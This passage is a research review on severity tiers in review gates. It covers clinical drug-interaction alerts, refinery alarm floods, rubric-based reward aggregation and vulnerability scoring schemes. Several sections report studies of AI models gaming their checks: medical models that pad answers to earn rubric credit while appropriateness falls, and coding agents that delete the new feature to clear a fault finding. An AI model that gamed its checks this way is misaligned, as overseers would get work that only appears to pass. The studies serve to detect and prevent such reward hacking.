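Clinicians responded to 57% of the 194 near-hard-stop alerts as intended, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 13.5% of them. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, so even an alert this hard to dismiss may become less effective over time.

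The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it early because four patients in the alert group had not received treatment they needed. They were among 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, a third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

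We can't tell whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to outweigh the delays it caused, because the researchers did not check how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan uses a milder obstacle. A doctor who wants to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs must phone a pharmacist for a password that changes every day. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%) over a year. Getting the password takes effort, so these overrides were probably deliberate. The researchers found no record of harm from the interactions, although 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare injury.

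Besides entering the password, doctors had to choose a reason for each override, but nearly all of them chose "others", which was not a useful explanation. The system logged 1,449 alerts, and the researchers reached the total of 170 by counting repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs as one.

### Graded alarms in laboratories and refineries

Laboratory experiments have given more encouraging results for graded alarms. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor helped with the second task, and its alarms indicated how likely a signal was, through either colour or the wording of a spoken message. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

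Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with on-off alarms. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better at both the monitoring task and a second task. When participants could check the raw data behind an alarm, both groups became better at monitoring, but only those with on-off alarms did worse at the second task.

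These experiments graded alarms by certainty, while hospital tiers grade them by severity. The results support telling reviewers how likely a finding is to be right, but they do not show that reviewers would respond as well to a label showing only how bad the consequences could be.

Severity tiers can also fail when too many alarms are in the top tier. In July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. About five hours after the first disturbance, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators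 faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

The refinery prioritised its alarms, but 87% of the 2,040 were set to high, so attending to high-priority alarms first would hardly have shortened an operator's list. The investigators criticised the number of alarms and their poor prioritisation, but also the control displays, instrument maintenance and a plant modification, so better priorities alone might not have prevented the explosion. EEMUA 191, a later industry guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

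### Which parts carry over to software review

The hospital studies are most relevant to gates where a person must respond to every finding. They suggest that turning minor findings into notes can make people somewhat more likely to heed the serious ones. But the minor alerts in these studies were not cosmetic, like a warning about a long line of code, because even a mild drug interaction could hurt a patient. Removing cosmetic checks from a gate is therefore safer than removing intermediate drug alerts. Cosmetic findings may also be easier for reviewers to recognise and skip, in which case removing them would improve attention less than the hospital figures suggest.

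Reviewers are also in a weaker position than doctors to judge whether an override is justified. A doctor usually knows the patient and has chosen the drug, whereas a person reviewing an AI agent's change did not write the code and may never have seen that part of the program. We can therefore infer little about reviewers' overrides from the finding that many doctors' overrides are appropriate. However, a reviewer can often run a test or ask the agent for evidence before deciding, while a doctor may have a patient waiting.

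Delays usually do less harm in software, so hard stops are more acceptable there. If the drug-dosing service's gate holds up a new report layout for three days, nobody is hurt. But if the service has been giving some patients too little of a drug, and a faulty maximum-dose check blocks the agent's correction, the underdosing would continue, much as the Philadelphia alert delayed treatment. A team that uses a hard stop for this check would need someone who can quickly examine the finding and release the change.

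The hospital studies also rely on severity levels that someone else assigned. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel regarded severity levels as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but its literature review found no agreement on their number or names. Companies that supply interaction databases rate the risk for a generic patient because they lack the details that would raise or lower it for a particular one. One panellist thought an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, since there is then less reason to accept the risk. By that reasoning, a moderate fault in an agent's code might justify blocking the change if the agent could fix it in seconds.

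## Which checks does an agent satisfy when it is optimised against all of them?

An agent that must pass every check has to address cosmetic findings that a person reviewing its work could skip. Which check it works on first depends on how hard each one is to satisfy and how much passing it helps the agent.

### Training on check results and repairing until they pass

When developers use check results as a training reward, the model changes, and any habits it learns carry over to later tasks, including those where no check runs. During repair, the agent reads the findings on one piece of work, revises the work and resubmits it until it passes the gate. The model stays the same, so a shortcut the agent takes affects only that piece of work.

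An agent repairing its work can recognise that a finding about the maximum dose matters more than one about line length, even if the gate treats them alike. A training reward is usually a single number, so the model learns that difference only if the rule for combining the checks reflects it. Training also involves many thousands of attempts, so the model is more likely to find shortcuts that an agent repairing a single change would never try.

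Economists have described a similar problem with human workers. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, rewarding the easily measured task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may neglect whatever the test does not cover. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better with weak incentives or a fixed wage. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, which is similar to separating cosmetic checks from safety-critical ones.

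The comparison is imperfect because a mixed gate does measure safety, although its checks may cover only some of the ways a dose can be wrong. Cosmetic work also need not take effort away from safety work if the agent can satisfy most cosmetic checks with little effort by running an automatic formatter.

### What two aggregation rules reward

Suppose a gate gives each change a weighted score. One safety-critical check has a weight of 3, 17 cosmetic checks have a weight of 1 each, and the pass mark is 80%. A change that fails the safety check and passes everything else scores 17 out of 20, or 85%, and gets through. It could also fail one cosmetic check and still get through.

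The team could raise the safety check's weight above 4.25, so that a change that fails it can no longer reach 80%. But the weight needed depends on how many cosmetic checks there are. With the dosing service's 3 safety-critical and 40 cosmetic checks, each safety-critical check would need a weight above 20 for a single failure to block the change. With another 40 cosmetic checks, the weight would have to exceed 40. A developer could therefore make a dose check ineffective just by adding naming rules to such a gate.

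An all-must-pass rule prevents this compensation, but it is a poor guide to where the agent should improve. Suppose the agent passes one safety check 90% of the time and each of 40 cosmetic checks 98% of the time, all independently. It then passes all 41 checks with probability 0.90 × 0.98^40, or about 40%. Raising the pass rate on the safety check by one percentage point adds 0.45 points to this probability, and doing the same for one cosmetic check adds 0.41.

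The gain from passing a check more often is the overall pass rate divided by that check's pass rate. The gain is slightly larger for the safety check here only because the agent fails it more often. If the agent failed a naming check even more often, the gain would be larger for the naming check.

Pass rates on cosmetic checks are also easier to improve together. If better formatting raised the pass rate on each of the 40 cosmetic checks from 98% to 99%, the agent would pass the gate 60% of the time instead of 40%. If the agent instead never failed the safety check, it would still pass the gate only 45% of the time.

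A third rule gives no reward to work that fails the safety check, and otherwise rewards the share of cosmetic checks passed. The table compares the three rules for one safety check and 40 cosmetic ones, with the same pass rates as before and the same weight of 3 for the safety check in the weighted sum.

| Rule | Reward if only the safety check fails | Gain from one more point on the safety check | Gain from one more point on one cosmetic check |
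|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 93% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| All must pass | 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Safety first, then cosmetic share | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Only the safety-first rule both stops cosmetic passes from making up for a failed safety check and makes the safety check worth much more than a cosmetic one. These figures don't account for how hard it is to improve on each check or for errors in the safety check.

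### A medical model trained on summed criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting others. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, usually of about 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a second model judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

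The researchers then had a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, give each trained model two scores out of 100. The coverage score used question-specific criteria like those in the training rubrics. The appropriateness score used criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

For the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. In one answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. In a repeat of the training with tests along the way, over half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

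A test on the untrained model helps explain the result. The researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while merely rewording an answer changed it by about 1.1. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about six points.

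Most of the easy criteria in this experiment were not cosmetic. A reminder to drink fluids, for example, is medically relevant, even if it matters less than an emergency referral. The experiment shows that meeting many easy criteria can compensate for failing a critical one, but it does not show that tidy formatting had this effect.

### Which changes to the reward helped?

The researchers retrained the smaller model with different rewards. Each figure for a trained model is the average of three training runs.

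| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Summed criteria, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

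The reweighted version comes closest to removing cosmetic checks from a score. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, and ignored formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%). It also penalised needless medical tests. These changes did not improve appropriateness, so formatting criteria were probably not the main cause of the problem. If all criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the positive weight, so the model could still earn most of its reward from other criteria.

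Grouping worked better. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria and sorted them into two to five groups. A group counts only if all its criteria hold:

reward = Σ (W_k × Π q_i) / Σ W_k

Here W_k is the total weight of group k, and q_i is 1 if criterion i in that group holds and 0 if not. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria. Under a sum, meeting one of them always earns a quarter of the group's weight. Under grouping, meeting it earns the whole weight if the other three hold and nothing otherwise. If each of the other three independently holds half the time, meeting it earns an eighth of the weight on average.

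This change recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under summed criteria, or about a third. Edits to the untrained model's answers suggest that it did so mainly by removing the reward for padding. Under the grouped reward, naming an extra item no longer raised the score. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, perhaps because many groups were already failing for other reasons.

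The groups followed the phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating and deciding what the patient should do next. They did not separate severe faults from minor ones, so a group could fail over a minor criterion, just as a mixed gate can block a change over a variable name. Rewards from different groups still added up, so a model could make up for failing one group by passing others. The result is evidence against summing every criterion separately, but the experiment did not test severity tiers.

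Putting everything in a single group resembles an all-must-pass rule, and it did as well on appropriateness as using several groups. However, it weakened the learning signal, because in about two thirds of cases all eight answers to a question received the same reward and the model learned nothing from comparing them. This may explain the lower coverage.

A mixed gate with many cosmetic checks could cause the same problem. Suppose that, early in training, the dosing agent passes one safety check half the time and each of 40 cosmetic checks 90% of the time. Fewer than 1% of its attempts would pass everything, and about 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures. If the safety check were separated out and rewarded alone, over 99% of groups would contain both passes and failures, so the agent in this example would learn about safety much sooner.

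Two alternatives to strict grouping also worked. Giving partial credit for each group produced an appropriateness score of 36.3, and having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score produced 36.7. The researchers therefore do not claim that requiring every criterion in a group to hold is the better rule. The successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion separately and then adding up the results.

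Appropriateness under summed criteria also rose, from 26.0 to 34.2, when the researchers added a criterion that had the judge check whether each answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. This criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. It covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result suggests that putting a large weight on one well-chosen check can work where tripling the weights of many specific ones did not.

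Changing the aggregation rule alone never brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model came closer. With the rewritten groups, a moderate penalty gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. With summed criteria, a penalty four times as strong gave 49.3 and 28.4. The model therefore learned more with the grouped reward, for a similar loss of appropriateness.

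Optimising less heavily against the same kind of rubric may be safer. The researchers also trained the model to imitate existing answers, each chosen because it had the highest rubric score of six, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the score than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement. However, the answers may have come from a better model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

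The size of the harm also depends on the judge and the subject. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8, a much smaller drop than under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a separate test that used the same four general criteria for every subject, summed rewards lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, many criteria required a derivation, and simply naming an item usually earned no credit.

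### Is the aggregation rule or the rubric at fault?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed a similar reversal but attributed it to what the rubrics left out. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximise its summed scores on medical and scientific rubrics, with either a weak or a strong judge doing the scoring. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

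The weak judge increasingly gave the model credit it did not deserve. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with a better judge solved only part of the problem. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

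Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer met by containing something. Only 8.6% was on criteria that it met by avoiding something undesirable or by being correct when the judge checked independently. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Some of the presence criteria concerned safety, such as asking for a disclaimer, and a model can satisfy those with stock phrases. Calling a check safety-critical does not make it harder to satisfy superficially. If the dosing service's check only looked for a comment stating the maximum dose, the agent could pass it with wrong code. A check that runs the calculation on extreme inputs would be harder to pass without enforcing the limit.

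Both explanations seem partly right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that changing the aggregation rule helps even when the criteria stay the same. But the new rule recovered only about a third of the loss, and adding one missing criterion to the sum helped nearly as much.

The judging errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued also suggest a risk in grouping criteria. The most common kind, 32.9% of 53,447 cases, was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. A judge could make the same error when it gives a single verdict on a group of criteria that must all hold, as the judge did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A software gate can avoid this error by running each test separately and having ordinary code confirm that all of them passed.

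### Rewards that put essential criteria first

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a rule close to the safety-first one above. They trained a model to answer questions about images and labelled each criterion essential or additional. The final reward was

reward = m_content × m_format × Σ w_k s_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is its score, from 0 to 1. The first factor, m_content, is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria with a weight of 3 each and four additional ones with a weight of 1 each. An answer that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others would earn 70% of the available reward under a plain sum, but earns nothing under this rule.

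"Essential" here means necessary for a sound answer, which is not the same as safety-critical. The other factor, m_format, is 0 if the answer gets stuck in repetition or mixes languages, so these faults of form can still reduce the whole reward to 0, though both are more serious than an untidy layout.

Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on verifiable final answers, depending on the training data. We cannot attribute this gain to the essential-criteria rule, because no experiment removed only that rule, and the baseline rewarded final answers rather than a plain sum of the same criteria.

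Such a rule makes errors on essential criteria matter more. If the judge wrongly passes one, a bad answer can receive the full sum, and if it wrongly fails one, a good answer gets nothing. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of answers. Where possible, the judge only extracted a value from the answer, without seeing the correct value, and ordinary code compared the two. When the researchers dropped this code, false credit for answers designed to deceive the judge rose from 18.0% to 21.2%.

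Other judges are much easier to satisfy. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the information or action the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. With either judge, a rule that put essential criteria first would often reward answers that did not meet them.

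Fan and Yoon also built severity into their reward. They classed criteria as nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication (something the answer must avoid), and gave the more serious classes higher weights. During training, the method gave more weight to kinds of criteria the model often failed, within limits meant to stop a nice-to-have from outweighing a must-have. But the reward summed the weighted results, so several nice-to-haves together could still outweigh a must-have. The experiments compared adjustable weights with fixed ones that already reflected severity, so they do not show whether ranking criteria by severity helped.

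*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave essential criteria larger weights, but a model could still compensate for missing one. Only a confirmed pitfall, such as a common false claim about an image, cancelled the credit for the answer and for the criteria it had met. A similar rule for the dosing service would cancel all credit if a dose exceeded the maximum, but let passed checks make up for a missing explanation. It would not protect against dangers that nobody had listed.

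### When an agent removes the work along with the fault

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, studied repair by agents whose models did not change. Wynter has an interest in the result through an affiliation with CodeAssure Labs, which develops the commercial checker in the study. The study used 25 pull requests from ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects. Most defects broke a project's own rules, such as those about which parts of a program may depend on each other. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times in each set-up. They could not compile the code or run its tests.

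Without the checker, the agents were told to review the pull request and fix any problems it had introduced. In the other two set-ups, they received the checker's findings. One of those set-ups also included a deletion check, which reported a finding if the agent removed a file that the pull request had added. The table gives the number of runs out of 125. A proper repair had to compile and keep the feature. The remaining runs failed in other ways.

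| Outcome and set-up | Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature removed** | | | |
| No checker | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Findings, no deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Findings and deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| **Proper repair** | | | |
| No checker | 32 | 57 | 56 |
| Findings, no deletion check | 67 | 87 | 106 |
| Findings and deletion check | 86 | 113 | 116 |

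The largest model had no gate to pass in its 125 runs without the checker, but it still removed the feature in 44 of them. Removing a new file that contains a fault does literally fix the problem, and may be the easiest way to do so. A gate that tested only whether the fault was gone would have passed 80% of this model's runs, although only 45% were proper repairs.

The medical rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the models added padding. A gate that tests only for faults can have the opposite effect and push agents to remove things. If every check on the dosing service looked for a dangerous calculation, a change that deleted the calculator would pass them all, so the gate would also need a check that the service still gives correct doses.

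The deletion check greatly reduced removals, but not every surviving feature worked. For the largest model, removals fell from 17 to 0, but proper repairs rose by only 10 because some of the rewritten code did not compile. That rise could be due to chance, while the gains for the two smaller models were statistically significant. The check also missed some removals. Across the study, 21 Python repairs kept the file but deleted the behaviour the pull request had added.

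An incomplete list of findings can also lead an agent to fix only the problems listed. One pull request contained four faulty calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. The smallest model fixed just that call in four of its five runs. Without the checker, it had repaired all four calls every time. The company has since changed the checker to report every faulty call.

The checker's findings may help agents less in ordinary use. The team configured the checker with the projects' rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and it detected all 31 defects. Agents with the checker also had different instructions and could take a second session if findings remained. The comparison with and without the deletion check better isolates that check's effect, because the instructions and session limit were the same.

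Wynter did not assign severity tiers or vary the number of cosmetic findings, so the study does not show whether trivial findings divert an agent from serious ones. On the five pull requests with two or three defects, agents given the checker's findings and the deletion check cleared every defect in 22 to 25 of 25 runs, depending on the model, though not all of this code compiled. These lists were short, so the agents rarely had to choose between findings. An agent given 40 cosmetic findings and one about a dose limit might have to choose, especially if the team allows it only one or two attempts.

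## How do security tools rate severity, and how reliable are the ratings?

Treating serious findings differently from minor ones only works if the severity ratings are sound. Security teams have long faced this problem, because researchers publish far more vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) than any organisation can fix at once. Each published vulnerability gets an identifier called a CVE, and several public schemes help teams decide which to fix first.

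Some of these schemes cannot rate a fault in code that an agent has just written, because the fault has no CVE. The schemes still affect automated gates, because scanners look up the outside components that a program uses, and many tools take their severity levels from the same scales.

### One vulnerability under four schemes

Suppose the drug-dosing service uses a web component made by another company. A researcher finds that anyone who can reach the service over the internet can overwrite its records, including the maximum doses, without logging in. An attacker cannot read the records or take the service offline.

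The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, a rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns them into a score. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula. For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, the score is the sum of two parts:

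exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The dosing flaw is as easy to exploit as the scale allows, so the four values in the first line are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. Exploitability is therefore 3.89. C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the data can be trusted) and availability. For this flaw, I is 0.56 and C and A are 0, so impact is 3.60. The sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which is rated High.

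A flaw that let the attacker read every record but change none would also score 7.5, as would one that only took the service offline. For a hospital, a corrupted dose limit could be much worse than either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier criticism that CVSS ignores consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device.

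CVSS 4.0, the newest version, replaces the formula with a table that groups combinations of metrics into classes of similar severity. The dosing flaw and the other two flaws tie again, at 8.7. According to FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, this base score reflects worst-case assumptions about attackers' activity and where the software runs, which hold until a user enters better information. The hospital could raise its own score by recording that tampering might injure someone, but the published base score would stay the same.

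The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily from sources such as published attack code and observed attacks. The estimate does not include how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation. If the dosing flaw's EPSS score stayed at 2% for a year, the chance of an attack within that year anywhere in the world, not just at this hospital, would be 1 − 0.98^(365/30), or about 22%.

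The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, without severity scores. CISA also publishes a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The user answers questions about whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect the organisation's mission and the public. The answers lead to one of four actions, summarised in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). Track and Track* both mean fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means fixing it sooner than usual, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible.

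| Scheme | What it measures | Before any attack | After attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | Technical severity | 7.5, High | 7.5, High |
| EPSS | Chance of attack within 30 days | 2% (assumed) | Probably higher |
| CISA's catalogue | Recorded attack | Not listed | Listed once CISA has the evidence |
| SSVC | Action to take | Attend | Act |

The SSVC results assume that tampering with doses could do irreversible harm. If the hospital used the same component only for its canteen menu, the advice would be Track before any attack and Attend afterwards. The flaw's CVSS base score would be the same in both cases.

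### What changed in 2026

Many tools take their severity scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST aimed to analyse and score every CVE until April 2026, when it gave up that goal because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up.

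NIST now prioritises three groups of vulnerabilities for analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Revamps Vulnerability Database Prioritization to Manage CVE Surge* (2026): those in CISA's catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that an executive order defines as critical. Other vulnerabilities still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't analyse them unless someone asks. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided one.

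A gate that reads these scores could therefore treat an unanalysed vulnerability as harmless. NIST labels such entries "lowest priority" but accepts that its criteria may miss some with a high impact. The gate could also overestimate a vulnerability's severity. When a vulnerability is published without details, NVD analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0, so a top score can mean that nobody outside the vendor knows what the flaw does.

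In June, CISA changed the rules for civilian federal agencies. Its binding directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases the deadline for fixing a vulnerability on four facts: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. It does not use severity scores. If attackers began to use the dosing flaw and it entered the catalogue, an agency with an exposed system would have three days to fix it, according to the HIPAA Journal. If the flaw gave total control, the agency would also have to check whether someone had already broken in. According to Securin, a security company, less urgent vulnerabilities have deadlines of 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next upgrade, and agencies must follow this timetable from 7 December 2026.

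The directive uses a simplified version of SSVC. SSVC distinguishes between no known attack, a published demonstration and active attacks, whereas the directive only distinguishes between vulnerabilities that are in the catalogue and those that are not. *SSVC September 2025 Release (v2025.9)* (2025) made SSVC easier to automate by introducing decision tables that software can read, with an outcome for every combination of answers.

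EPSS moved to version 5 in June. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, which helped create the system, reports a test of how well each version ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. The new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.025.

### How a rating reaches a merge rule

A code scanner usually assigns severity to a rule when the rule is written. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, gives each security rule a number from 0 to 10 based on the CVSS scores of published vulnerabilities of the same type. The number is the 75th percentile of those scores, meaning that three quarters of the vulnerabilities score at or below it. GitHub then uses the CVSS bands to convert the number to a severity level, and administrators set their merge threshold by that level.

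This method rates the type of flaw and ignores where the scanner found it, so a rule about unchecked input has the same severity level in the dose calculator as in a script that draws the canteen menu. The type is also only a rough guide to severity. Koscinski and colleagues found a wide range of scores within each of the five most common types in their data, which include reading beyond the end of a block of memory.

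AI reviewers choose a severity level for each finding, so they can take the surrounding code into account. In May 2026, GitHub added High, Medium and Low labels to Copilot's code review comments. Copilot also began grouping similar comments, so a suggestion to rename a variable appears once even if the variable occurs many times. GitHub presented the labels as a way for developers to decide what to address first, but did not define the three levels in its announcement.

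Other products divide findings differently. Anthropic's reviewer and CodeRabbit each have their own labels, and the instructions for VibeOps, another AI reviewer, require it to give each finding one of four levels from critical to low. A team using several of these tools cannot assume that a "High" from one means the same as a "High" from another.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) used the VibeOps instructions to compare five language models on 150 code changes. One of its measures gives a critical finding a weight of 4, a high one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5, so eight low findings count as much as one critical finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.365 to 0.343 on a score that combines precision and recall, but lost by 0.485 to 0.543 when findings were weighted by severity.

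Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the models' labels matched the severity an expert would assign. When the agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found a known bug, they usually ranked it near the top of their lists. But an agent could rank a bug near the top and still label it either High or Medium, and a merge rule depends on the label.

Experts' severity ratings are also an uncertain standard for judging an AI reviewer. The two developers who rated severity for Tufano and colleagues agreed only modestly, so an AI reviewer that disagrees with one expert might agree with another.

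### Do human raters agree?

CVSS should produce more consistent ratings than a free choice between High and Low, because it splits the judgement into narrow questions with published definitions. Wunder and colleagues tested this by asking 196 people who used CVSS at work to each rate four short descriptions of common security problems.

One type of flaw lets an attacker leave a malicious script on a web page, where it runs when somebody opens the page. Fifty-eight per cent of raters agreed with the official guidance that this attack needs a user's participation, and the rest disagreed. Raters also split roughly 60 to 40 on scope, the metric that records whether the damage can spread beyond the faulty component, for all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. One participant compared other people's opinions on scope to "coin tosses".

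A single disagreement of this kind can decide whether a change is merged. Suppose the attack on the dosing service worked only when an employee opened a certain page. A rater who didn't count opening the page as user interaction would still score the flaw 7.5, or High. A rater who did would use 0.62 instead of 0.85 for user interaction, lowering the score to 6.5, or Medium. A gate that blocks High findings would stop the change in the first case and pass it in the second.

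People also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same problems again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday ratings. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and problems that experienced users had called difficult, and participants had only a short description to work from. At work, 55% of them always or often had a colleague review their scores. Agreement seems better between two official bodies. Ratings from ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial systems, were 79.4% aligned with NIST's, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 07/07/2026* (2026), but the two bodies sometimes disagreed about whether an attack needed a user's participation.

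More experienced participants were not more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents while rating were. About 30% of all participants had never read those documents. These results suggest that a team could improve its ratings by giving raters definitions and worked examples to consult as they rate.

Wunder and colleagues also included two problems that an attacker cannot exploit directly: a server that announces its software version, and a website that omits a setting that protects its cookies from scripts. Some participants said that neither was a vulnerability, but the most common rating for the server problem was Medium. Another participant, who thought the calculated score was too high, got a Low score by pretending that an attacker would need physical access. The researchers warn that scoring such weaknesses with CVSS may draw attention away from urgent vulnerabilities.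 The same could happen in a gate if a safety scale assigns a middling score to every departure from good practice.

### Where the schemes disagree

Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a research tool called the Exploitability Index to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The four systems agreed on a vulnerability's level barely more often than chance would predict, and only five vulnerabilities ranked in the top 100 of all four.

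Part of this disagreement comes from how the researchers compared the systems. They divided most of the scales into ten equal steps and checked whether two systems put a vulnerability on the same step. EPSS gives nearly every vulnerability a probability below 10%, so it would disagree with CVSS on this test even if both ranked the vulnerabilities in the same order. Some pairs of systems did show weak to moderate agreement in how they ranked vulnerabilities. We should also expect a measure of damage to differ from a measure of likelihood, because a vulnerability can be severe but unlikely to be exploited.

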